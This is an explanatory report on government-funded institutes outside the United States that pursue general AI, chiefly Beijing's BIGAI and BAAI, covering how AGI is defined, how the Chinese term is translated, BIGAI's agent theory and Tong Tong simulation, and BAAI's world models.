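# State-Funded Research Institutes Pursuing General AI Outside the United States

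## What counts as a state-funded institute pursuing general AI

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the work towards it. Several governments outside the United States also fund such work, through research institutes that either name general AI as their goal or build the kind of model the companies hope will lead to it. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the goal in its name. Public institutes in Abu Dhabi, Switzerland and Singapore build general-purpose models but mostly talk about languages, openness and national independence. Whether all these institutes count depends on the definition of general AI, which people in the field disagree about.

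### Models, scale and the frontier

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that its developers or others can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. Developers first train them to predict text. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for each possible next word fragment. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the fragment that came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results.

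Scale matters because prediction improves fairly regularly as developers add parameters, data and computation, following what researchers call scaling laws. The largest models are very expensive because a training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Money is not always enough to get these chips, since the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China. Beijing's city government was already describing the need for computing power as "urgent" in 2023, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*.

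An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Chen and Gu (2026) called it the largest open model in the world by parameter count in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. A developer who publishes a model's parameters does not have to publish its training data or code, and cannot take the parameters back.

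A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so models lose the label quickly. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four companies each released a major new model that briefly led the capability rankings. An institute on a fixed annual budget has trouble keeping up with that pace, and most state institutes work some distance behind the frontier.

### An aim without an agreed meaning

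The dates above come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of its text, and people then checked it. The study lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Surveys of researchers often use a similar standard, AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Other definitions require a single ability, such as pursuing complex goals without instructions about method, automating AI research, or running scientific research from hypothesis to experiment. "Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences, such as economic change on the scale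 of the Industrial Revolution, rather than its abilities.

The remaining definition compares AI with an educated person's mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives equal weight to the ten broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in human cognition and measures them with tests adapted from those made for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure only mental abilities. That is a serious omission for some Chinese institutes, which work on embodied AI (AI that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body) and regard the body as part of how general intelligence comes about.

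The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For full automation of labour, a target in the same survey that sounds similar, the median date was 2116.

The people who define general AI are not neutral either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats general intelligence as a contested concept, one that rival parties know is disputed and interpret in their own favour. In its example, the 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, both sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. Google DeepMind tried to avoid this problem by defining levels that rate how well a system performs separately from how broadly. It placed the frontier language models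 of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserved the usual sense of AGI for a later level, "Competent AGI". But DeepMind is itself a developer, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from the companies whose models will be judged by them, which ties each definition to the features of a particular product.

Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, told an interviewer that most company people who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds and attract attention. Institute directors have the same interest. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reproduces his remarks, in which he also calls his own institute's simulated child, Tong Tong, the first AGI agent. That is true only if AGI means an agent that grows step by step from simple beginnings, which is how he defines it. In July 2026 he said more bluntly that general AI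 is in essence "making people" (造人), according to *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

### One Chinese phrase, several translations

Much of what outsiders believe about China's aims depends on how they read one phrase, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "for general use", as in the Chinese name of General Motors. So the phrase can mean AI that serves many purposes, such as any good chatbot, or it can mean AGI.

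The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence translates literally as "general artificial intelligence", so "general" describes the AI rather than the intelligence. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) preferred the Chinese order because it doesn't suggest that the goal must resemble a human mind. From hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the phrase refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might end up below, near or above human level.

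Hannas and Chang later took a firmer position in an interview with Kuo, a writer for The Diplomat. They said that their team had by then studied thousands of documents, that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, and that "AGI" often appears in brackets after the Chinese phrase. According to them, Ben Goertzel, a researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the same concept. They said Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but worried that people would misread the abbreviation GAI.

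This is good evidence about how researchers write, but weaker evidence about officials, who may pick a phrase because it commits them to little. The Chinese government's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes half a sentence about exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Johanna Costigan translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI" and takes "general" to refer to the tool's uses. In the same collection, Paul Triolo writes "artificial general intelligence". The translation firm Euclera uses "general AI" in its English version of the plan.

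The consultancy Trivium China went further in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, where Kendra Schaefer wrote that the plan was the first important national policy paper in China to mention AGI openly. But the same Chinese characters appear in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, in a passage about mathematical models and theory, and in the account of a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Schaefer's claim holds only if the phrase meant something weaker in 2017. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reads the phrase as AGI throughout and quotes it from the 2017 plan, but a few paragraphs later says that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

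Mistakes of this kind spread easily. A post on the online forum LessWrong carried the headline *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A commenter called the phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and warned against drawing such a conclusion from a machine translation, which seems right. The phrase alone doesn't show whether an institute is pursuing AGI, but the task its founders gave it can. The Beijing institute's task, for example, is to create "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which describes AGI however the phrase is translated.

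### A three-part test

A body counts as a state-funded institute pursuing general AI if it meets all of these conditions:

- A public authority founded it or mainly pays for it.
- It does research itself and is not a company.
- Its own documents name general AI as an aim, or it builds general-purpose models as a step towards general AI.

"Public authority" includes cities, since city governments finance the main Chinese institutes. A body must also do its own research, which excludes ministries and grant-making agencies. An institute's own documents are decent evidence of its goals, but they don't show how close it is to reaching them.

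The condition about aims is the loosest. It covers both professed AGI projects and builders of general-purpose models, so an institute that describes its work as *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, will usually meet it. The condition also admits borderline cases. A Swiss or Singaporean team that builds a language model for its own region may have no interest in AGI, and it qualifies only on the view that such models are a step toward AGI whatever their makers intend. Most of the leading companies hold that view, but a reader who rejects it would exclude those institutes.

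Some well-known organisations fall outside, for different reasons.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he aspires to create AGI, but the company is private and grew out of a hedge fund. Its R1 model of early 2025 convinced many observers that China could compete at the frontier. DeepSeek's open releases suit the government's policy, and Charles Sun, writing in the DigiChina collection, explains them as a commercial bet by a firm that is short of chips and so gives its model away and competes on efficiency.

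Zhipu is harder to classify. It grew out of Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, state-backed funds hold shares in it, and it adapts its models to Chinese chips partly to win public contracts. It also has its own AGI programme. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported that its founder, Tang Jie, announced a "Touch High" research plan to staff in an internal letter. But Zhipu is a company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and, unlike a public institute, has to answer to investors.

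The rule against companies excludes Humain, in Saudi Arabia, because it is a commercial business, though any account of national models in the Gulf would be incomplete without it. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set it up in 2025 and owns it, and it develops Arabic language models alongside a large data-centre business. Its purpose is closer to that of the public institute in neighbouring Abu Dhabi than to DeepSeek's.

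The UK AI Security Institute is hard to classify because of its aim. It is part of the British government and employs its own researchers, but they test other developers' models for dangerous abilities and study how to make AI safer. Sarma and colleagues, who want governments to expand outside evaluation of AI companies' models, mention it among the bodies that do this work.

Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, does a great deal of AI research with Canadian and Quebec public money. General AI is not its declared aim, and it does not build general-purpose models as a step toward that goal. Individual researchers at Mila may care a lot about AGI, and Bengio does, mostly because he sees it as a danger. But the test applies to the institute.

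### Why governments pay when companies lead

The Diplomat's *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China*, published soon after GPT-4, attributes the state's role in China to commercial pressure on company laboratories. OpenAI and DeepMind spent years on research before their backers saw much revenue, but the laboratories of Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had to raise their owners' profits, and many of their researchers consulted for the business units. Chinese companies therefore left major technological advances to the state, which from about 2020 paid for laboratories directly through rich city governments and expected private firms to turn the results into products.

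This plausibly explains why the institutes were created, but it is now a weaker argument for keeping them, because DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 both came from private Chinese firms. Ben Murphy, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, points out that a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs happens in state universities and institutes in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies are slow to pick them up. Chinese planners have noticed this problem, and the new Five-Year Plan responds by steering projects, data and researchers towards companies.

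Governments would have other reasons to fund institutes even if companies were less timid. One is independence, since a government that relies on foreign models can lose access to them, and a foreign company has little reason to train a model carefully in Swiss German or Tamil. Another is to support research that the market neglects. The measures that Beijing's city government adopted in 2023 included money for alternative routes to general AI as well as help for large models. A company racing to improve its current product has less reason to pay for those alternatives. Governments can also use institutes to bring senior people home. Zhu came back from a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Harry Shum, who leads the institute in Shenzhen, had been a senior executive at Microsoft.

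### The main institutes

The founding years and funders of the Chinese institutes below come from The Diplomat and the Jamestown Foundation. Shenzhen's International Digital Economy Academy is the most doubtful inclusion because its declared field is AI and the digital economy in general. It is included because it has published language models. South Korea has no entry because its national model programme mainly funds companies, and the European Union has none because its shared laboratory is still only planned.

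| Institute | Country | Founded | Main payer | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | China | 2018 | Beijing city government, with the science ministry | Independent AI research, including general models |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | China | 2020 | Beijing city government, with the science and education ministries | General agents with core human cognitive abilities |
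| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | 2020 | Shanghai city government | A general AI platform |
| International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA) | China | 2020 | Shenzhen city government | Advanced AI research and its use in industry |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | United Arab Emirates | 2019 | Abu Dhabi government | AI research and teaching, including foundation models |
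| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Abu Dhabi government | Applied research, including the Falcon general-purpose models |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Switzerland | 2023 | Federal government, through its two technical universities | Open, multilingual models for public use |
| Research and Development Center for Large Language Models | Japan | 2024 | Education and science ministry | Open Japanese language models and research into how they work |
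| BharatGen | India | 2024 | Department of Science and Technology | Models for India's languages |
| AI Singapore | Singapore | 2017 | National Research Foundation | National AI skills, and models for Southeast Asian languages |

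## Agents with built-in values: the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in late 2020. It was the first Chinese AI laboratory to openly make general AI its sole mission, according to *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The institute has room for 1,000 staff and works closely with Peking University and Tsinghua University. It has hired about thirty leading scientists who trained at American and British universities.

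Its founder and director, Song-Chun Zhu, received his doctorate from Harvard in 1996 under the mathematician David Mumford. As a professor in Los Angeles, he worked mainly on computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images. In 2005 he built what his institute calls the world's first large set of annotated images, helping to start the data-driven research that he now criticises. Zhu has told state bodies that BIGAI is as important as the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

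BIGAI describes its mission in *About Us* as finding "a unified theory of artificial intelligence" and using it to create general agents. An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them to reach goals. BIGAI's groups work on vision, language, robotics, reasoning and cooperation among agents. They are also developing an operating system for agents, TongOS, and a programming language, TongPL, for describing tasks, actions and values. Both names begin with the *tong* of *tongyong*, which means "general".

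### Small data, big tasks

Zhu describes most current AI as "big data, small task", meaning that engineers train a system on an enormous number of examples for one narrow objective, such as naming the object in a photograph. Language models also start with a narrow objective, predicting text, but they learn much else from it.

BIGAI aims to build an agent that can handle many kinds of task after seeing few examples. Such an agent has to bring knowledge to each new scene. If a cup stands at the edge of a table and a toddler is walking towards it, an adult who has never seen that table can tell what may happen and whether to step in. The adult relies on a little physics and some understanding of toddlers, and Zhu wants to give machines the same kind of common sense.

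Zhu's favourite comparison is between a parrot, which can mimic many words, and a crow, which pursues its own goals in the real world. It appears in a March 2025 feature in the journal Science, which BIGAI republished as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*. BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article, so it is better evidence of how Zhu presents his work than of what outsiders think of it. The article also presents the low training cost of DeepSeek's chatbot as good news for his approach. That is a stretch, because DeepSeek used less computation but still trained a language model on a vast amount of text.

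The slogan also understates how much data a child gets. A five-year-old has had years of continuous sight, sound and touch, and was born with a brain that evolution had already shaped. The narrower claim that a child needs few *labelled* examples is true. Zhu can still argue that a machine should start with some built-in structure, as a child does.

### Architecture, capabilities and values

In his CUV theory, Zhu treats an agent as a point in a mathematical space (C, U, V), and its learning and growth as movement through that space.

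C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions, including how the agent reasons, learns and chooses. U is a set of potential functions, a term from physics, and represents the agent's ability to understand its environment and act on it through perception, language and movement. V is a hierarchy of value functions, which supply motivation. A value function assigns a number to a state of the world according to how desirable it is.

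Suppose a simulated child enters a kitchen and finds milk on the floor. U lets the child recognise the milk, work out that someone might slip, and use a cloth. V assigns a low value to a wet floor, a higher one to a dry floor, and perhaps a still higher one to a grandmother who has not fallen. C compares the states the child could bring about, weighs the effort against other things the child wants, and produces a plan. In simplified form, the agent chooses the reachable state *s* with the highest V(*s*), where U determines which states are reachable and C searches them. The child sets itself the task of cleaning the floor, without being told to, because its values rank a dry floor above a wet one.

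The main attraction of CUV is that it represents an agent's values separately from its abilities. Two agents with identical abilities can behave very differently if their values differ.

In a Tencent Technology interview published in July 2026, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, Zhu used the same ideas to define general AI by three features. It can handle unlimited tasks, including ones outside any preset list. It sets its own tasks, forming goals and adjusting its plans in response to feedback. Its values drive its actions, so it knows why it is doing something and whether it should.

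An observer can roughly test whether a system can handle unlimited tasks by giving it problems its builders did not foresee. Values are harder to test for, because an agent that wipes up the milk would look the same whether it acted because of a value function, training that rewarded tidy floors, or a hidden instruction. Zhu's third mark is a claim about the causes of behaviour, so checking it requires looking inside the system.

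Zhu thinks people will be able to look inside these agents. At a 2023 conference on AI safety, he told the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that engineers could start an agent in a "cage", with narrow abilities and values, and loosen the limits as it proved safe. He argued that people can control an agent better if they can write down its architecture explicitly. This argument depends on the explicit parts determining most of the agent's behavior. An agent that uses a large neural network for vision has a part that nobody can read, even if its value functions are clear.

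On the question of whose values go in, Zhu talks about Chinese philosophy of the heart-mind and the golden rule. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) gives a more political reading, in which developers inject values partly to protect the Communist Party's priorities, and those values then steer what the AI explores and learns. Both readings can be true, because V in CUV is just a set of functions and the mathematics does not favour kindness over party loyalty.

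### Tong Tong's childhood

BIGAI's main demonstration of the theory is Tong Tong, a simulated Chinese girl whose world has grown in stages. Zhu described the stages to the state broadcaster CGTN in remarks that Geopolitechs reproduces. The first was a desk with toys, where Tong Tong learned to pick things up, move them and stack them into shapes. The second was a room where it could walk, dance and turn somersaults. The third was a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, where it interacted with simulated parents and grandparents and later a younger brother, Tian Tian. After that Tong Tong went to kindergarten.

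The most recent setting in Zhu's account is a simulated town, where the tasks are more abstract. One example is finding out who was responsible for an incident by going back and forth between people and piecing together what they know. Tasks at a desk require only an understanding of physics, while those in a family also involve other people's wishes, and those in a town involve strangers who may know things Tong Tong does not.

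BIGAI showed version 3.0 at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026 and announced improvements in spatial, cognitive and social intelligence. At the same time it released TongBrain (通脑), software meant to connect such agents to physical robots.

The institute has also published a general simulator, which gives an idea of what these worlds contain. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is built on Unreal Engine, a commercial video-game engine. It has 115 indoor scenes, from flats and cafés to a medieval castle, and a continuous outdoor city with schools, hospitals, shops and traffic. Designers laid out the first indoor scenes by hand. A program then cut them into separate rooms, joined the rooms in new combinations at the door frames, moved the furniture and swapped objects for others of the same type. Designers discarded or repaired the results that made no sense.

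This is a sensible way to get variety, but the "unlimited tasks" are endless arrangements of a fixed library of objects, with 28 ways of interacting with them, and a real kitchen isn't limited to a fixed list. Sun and colleagues also write that, across the field, very fast simulators simplify what happens when objects touch, while those that get the physics right need far more computation.

The background characters in TongSIM run on a mixture of fixed rules and large language models. The institute rejects language models as a route to general AI but uses them in the world where it trains its alternative. Zhu accepts that they are useful tools, though he contrasts the two approaches more sharply in his speeches than the institute does in practice.

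### The Tong Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. Chatbots can now pass such tests, and Zhu wanted a broader one. *The Tong Test*, published in the journal Engineering by Peng, Han and colleagues from BIGAI and universities, argues that testers should place an AI in a simulated world where it must deal with changing objects and people. It names five characteristics to look for. Three are the marks that Zhu uses, and the other two are causal understanding and having a body.

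The test has two dimensions, ability and value, which correspond to U and V. Five levels mark an agent's progress towards general AI. Because the simulated world can keep generating new situations, a developer cannot prepare an agent by training it on the answers, as is possible with a fixed set of questions.

In the standard example, a baby sits on the floor crying and the tester watches what the agent does. An agent with poor ability may not recognise the crying or guess its cause. A capable agent with different values may understand and still go on playing. A conversational test would miss the second failure, because a system can easily say it would comfort the baby.

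In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, found the test fairly reasonable but called it a test of "human-capable AGI", since an intelligence quite unlike ours might do badly on it. He also doubted that any single test could be decisive, because different systems will be strong on different dimensions. His first objection is a fair point about the word "general", but it does little to weaken the test because BIGAI openly aims to build human-like agents.

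BIGAI's own team, using its own test, judged that Tong Tong, its simulated child, matches a child of five or six in some cognitive and behavioural abilities. Tencent Technology reported the claim as the team's own assessment. The 2025 feature in Science described a girl who looks three or four, but that refers only to the character's appearance, which artists can set to any age.

For an outside check, independent testers would have to choose the tasks, give the same ones to real five-year-olds, and control what information the agent receives. TongSIM can supply exact information about a scene, including which pixels belong to which object. An agent that uses this information skips much of the perceiving that a child has to do, so its score would be hard to compare with a child's. BIGAI's age comparison is a milestone for its own project, not the result of a developmental test.

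### Zhu's case against language models

Zhu stayed away from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI event, for seven years. He returned on 19 July 2026 with a long attack on the industry, which he published as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026). Much of it concerns money and politics. He thinks that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington have together sold the world a story about AGI, and that Chinese conferences repeat it. Behind the polemic is a technical argument, which runs as follows when the speech and his interview with Tencent Technology are put together:

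1. A language model learns the probabilities of sequences of language. It is a tool for matching statistical patterns.
2. Matching patterns in language does not give a system real understanding, reasoning or a grasp of cause and effect. In a 2025 book Zhu compared such a model to a brain in a vat, which can talk but has no connection to the world its words describe.
3. An agent's architecture limits the abilities it can acquire. Animals of different species have different cognitive architectures, and no amount of extra training takes an animal past the limits of its own.
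4. General AI needs physical common sense, social understanding, self-set tasks and values of its own, all of which lie beyond the architecture of a language model.
5. So more parameters, data and computing power will not turn a language model into general AI.

He had earlier made the same point by comparing China's work on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*).

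The first premise is true of the first stage of training but less true of the later stage, when a model also learns from the results of its actions on checkable tasks.

Most of the disagreement is over the second premise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that predicting the next symbol well already involves reasoning, and that the brain plausibly learns by prediction. On his view, a model predicts the last line of a detective story best if it works out who did it. Zhu's description of how a model learns doesn't establish what it learns, so the second premise needs separate evidence.

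The third premise is an analogy that may not carry over. Evolution gave cats a fixed brain structure, while engineers use the same kind of network for text, images, protein structures and robot control. That kind of network has limits, but Zhu gives no argument about where they are.

The fourth premise partly builds the conclusion into the definition of general AI. If an AI must have its own values to count as general, a system that does every human job superbly on request would not qualify. Zhu can define the term that way, but most people who argue about AGI use a definition that such a system would meet.

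Many others in China share Zhu's doubts about language models. Hannas and colleagues quote Harry Shum, the heads of several state laboratories and even Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, as doubting that language models will be enough. Tang thinks that scaling still has a long way to go but wants models to have a body in the world. In July 2026 the veteran computer scientist Li Guojie told the 21st Century Business Herald that true AGI would be hard to build with the transformer, the network design behind language models, alone. Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers on the subject, kept 63 and highlighted 24 that tackle the shortcomings of language models. These papers show that the doubts appear in published research, but the count doesn't measure how common they are because the search was for such papers.

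### What the results of late 2026 do to the argument

Zhu had said that language models lack causal and mathematical reasoning. Later evidence has badly weakened the claim about mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

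ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for Zhu because it looks a little like what he asks for. It consists of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover by acting what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026 the foundation verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these scores in two posts that month.

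A system that only repeated patterns from text should do badly here, because each game's rules are new to it and it can learn them only by trial and error. Working out that one action opens a door and another resets the level is causal learning on a small scale. The rise from almost nothing took eight months, four of them after Zhu's speech.

Zhu's July interview suggests how he would reply. In it, he complained that the industry mistakes outward performance on tests for inner intelligence. He would probably point out that people designed the games and decided what winning meant, so the model discovered a goal but did not have one of its own. It also played only because someone started it. The games contain no other people with their own intentions, and Zhu regards social intelligence as the last barrier to AGI. He says every current language model hands in a blank answer sheet on it. He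 could add that the gap between 70.3% and 100% shows how much depends on what engineers build around a model.

This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that language models cannot learn cause and effect with the much weaker claim that they have no goals of their own. Being unable to learn cause and effect would seriously limit what such systems can do, while having no goals might even be good news, since many people would prefer a very capable machine that waits for instructions. The claim about social intelligence can be tested, and a blank answer sheet seems too strong a description of systems that hold conversations, negotiate and infer what a user meant.

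Zhu's narrowest claim, that enlarging the models is not enough by itself, has held up better. The systems that did well on ARC-AGI-3 had extensive further training and, in one case, a specially adapted setup. But their developers added to language models and did not need the new architecture that Zhu said would have to replace them.

Some of China's robotics companies now worry about the opposite problem. On 23 October 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, executives from Zhipu and three companies in robotics, simulation and business software held a public discussion in Beijing. 刘 (2026) published the transcript as *对话智谱、银河通用、光轮、滴普* and asked in the headline whether large language models would "eat" embodied ones, meaning that a general model would learn to control robots too and specialised work on embodied AI would become a branch of it.

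TongSIM's code is public and lets outside models control its simulated bodies, so independent researchers could put Tong Tong and a language-model agent in the same unfamiliar household and see which one notices the baby. Until someone does this, the comparison is uneven, because outsiders have checked results from language-model systems, while the evidence for Tong Tong comes mostly from its makers. Tencent Technology was fair to call Zhu's route either far-sighted or a still unproven academic bet.

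### Brain-like networks and a simulated city

BIGAI is one of several Chinese state institutes pursuing an alternative route to general AI. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the main center for work that copies the brain more closely. Zeng Yi, who leads a laboratory there, is building a platform for general AI out of spiking neural networks. In an ordinary artificial network, each unit passes a number to the next layer. A spiking unit accumulates input until it reaches a threshold and then fires a pulse, as a nerve cell does, so the timing of the pulses carries information. Zeng believes that AI will be meaningful and beneficial only if it mirrors the brain's structure and evolution.

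Xu Bo, the institute's director, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming make a more modest case. Language models grow by adding more units, layers and connections, while the brain has many kinds of nerve cell, selective wiring and specialised regions. They also want to improve or replace backpropagation, the computationally intensive procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter from the error in the output. One candidate is a biological rule that strengthens or weakens a connection depending on which of its two cells fires first. Brain-like networks might use much less energy, but they would not necessarily be more general. The brain shows that one such design works, but not which of its features are needed.

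The same institute also builds conventional large models. With Huawei and a sister institute in Wuhan, it developed Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data that was first released in 2021 and whose third version has a claimed 100 billion parameters. Its researchers are therefore backing several approaches at once, as Beijing's city government does in its 2023 measures. The "new paths" in those measures include brain-inspired and embodied intelligence. The city also calls for a unified theoretical framework, testing standards and programming languages, which closely resemble BIGAI's own work.

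Several of these projects involve Wuhan, a large industrial city in central China. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. In November 2022 Peking University set up a second institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its main project is a "large-scale social simulator", which applies the idea of Tong Tong's town to a whole population. According to Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's laboratory for multi-agent systems, the simulator contains a virtual society of millions of people, and researchers can use it to simulate the long-term effects of different policies.

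Zhu announced version 1.0 in October 2024. He said that it would allow experiments that social scientists cannot run on real cities, and that officials could use it for early warnings and to monitor the movement of people. Such monitoring sounds a lot like surveillance, whatever the system's value for science. The hope for general AI is that agents will pick up common sense and values, which Zhu thinks language models lack, by learning from a detailed copy of human life rather than from text on the internet.

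*Wuhan's AI Development* treats all this as a test run for the whole country, in which AI manages the city, learns from managing it and grows towards AGI. It cites official announcements, speeches and funding guides, which are good evidence of intention. The evidence of achievement is thinner. Wu Zhiqiang, the Wuhan institute's executive director, said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and the city's AI computing centre reported that it served about 300 companies by that September. Those companies are using ordinary AI services, so their number is little evidence of whether an agent has learned anything general from the city.

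## Models of the physical world: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Zhiyuan in Chinese, opened in Beijing in 2018, two years before BIGAI. Its leaders agree with Zhu that text teaches a machine too little about the world. Zhu wants to solve this with a new architecture, whereas BAAI has kept the basic method of language models, predicting what comes next, and has spent several years changing what the model predicts.

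### From WuDao to WuJie

In 2020 BAAI assembled more than a hundred researchers for its first big project, building large models. In June 2021 it presented WuDao 2.0, a model for text and images with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. WuDao was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the network for any one input, so its parameter count was a poor measure of its ability compared with GPT-3. It was still a serious engineering effort by a public institute a year and a half before ChatGPT.

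WuDao means roughly "awakening to the Way". The name of the later series, WuJie, replaces "Way" with a character for "realm" or "world". BAAI launched WuJie in June 2025 with a multimodal model (one that handles several kinds of data), a model for brain science and a "brain" for robots, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu, 2026). In Phoenix Technology's *对话智源王仲远* (2026), BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, described the plan behind the series, which is to move from language models to multimodal models, then to world models, and finally to "physical AGI".

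The academy formally began work on a general world model in early 2026 and showed the result, Physis-v0.1, at its conference on 12 June. CGTN (2026) repeated BAAI's description of it as the world's first general world foundation model. Whether it was first depends on what counts as a world model, which people in the field disagree about.

### What a world model predicts

Where a language model predicts the next word fragment, a world model predicts the next state of an environment, given its present state and an action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, writes one common version as

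*z*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *z*ₜ is a learned summary of everything observed up to time *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action taken then. The formula gives a probability for each possible next summary. For example, a good model predicts that pushing an open bottle of water at the edge of a table will make it fall and wet the floor, and that gripping it firmly will not. A robot with such a model can simulate several actions and then carry out the best one.

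World models predate their current popularity. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict a video game's next state from its current state and the player's action. They let an agent practise inside those predictions, which Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026) calls the agent's "dream".

Developers also have to choose whether a model predicts images, named physical quantities such as positions, or a hidden code whose individual numbers have no agreed meaning. People can check images easily, but a model that draws them uses much of its computation on details like wallpaper. Wang sorts existing work into four approaches, centred on language, pixels, three-dimensional structure and compressed visual codes. He places BAAI in a fifth, which combines language with visual codes in one hidden representation that can be turned back into different kinds of data.

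Wang insists that a video generator is not a world model, because it can produce a herd of flying pigs. His objection is reasonable, though his classification also suits his own institute. 韦 (2026), in *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？*, found that almost every company at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference defined "world model" to fit what it was already making.

### Emu: images, video and text in one sequence

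BAAI's route to world models began with Emu, a family of multimodal models. Before Emu, most systems used one kind of network to draw pictures and another to describe them. *Emu3* (2024) gives the recipe for replacing both with a single network of 8 billion parameters:

1. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns each picture into a string of discrete symbols, or tokens. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens, each chosen from a list of 32,768. Four consecutive video frames also become 4,096 tokens, because the tokenizer compresses time as well as space.
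2. The developers lay out each example as a document. The caption comes first, then a note in plain text giving the resolution and, for video, the frame rate and length, and then the picture tokens. Special markers show where the picture starts and ends, and where a row or a frame ends.
3. In some of the documents the caption comes after the picture, so that the network also learns to describe what it sees.
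4. The network learns to predict every token from those before it, as a language model does. Mistakes on picture tokens count half as much as mistakes on text, because pictures would otherwise swamp the few words around them.
5. Training starts with text and still images. Video comes later, when the developers lengthen the sequence the network can take in from 5,120 to 131,072 tokens.

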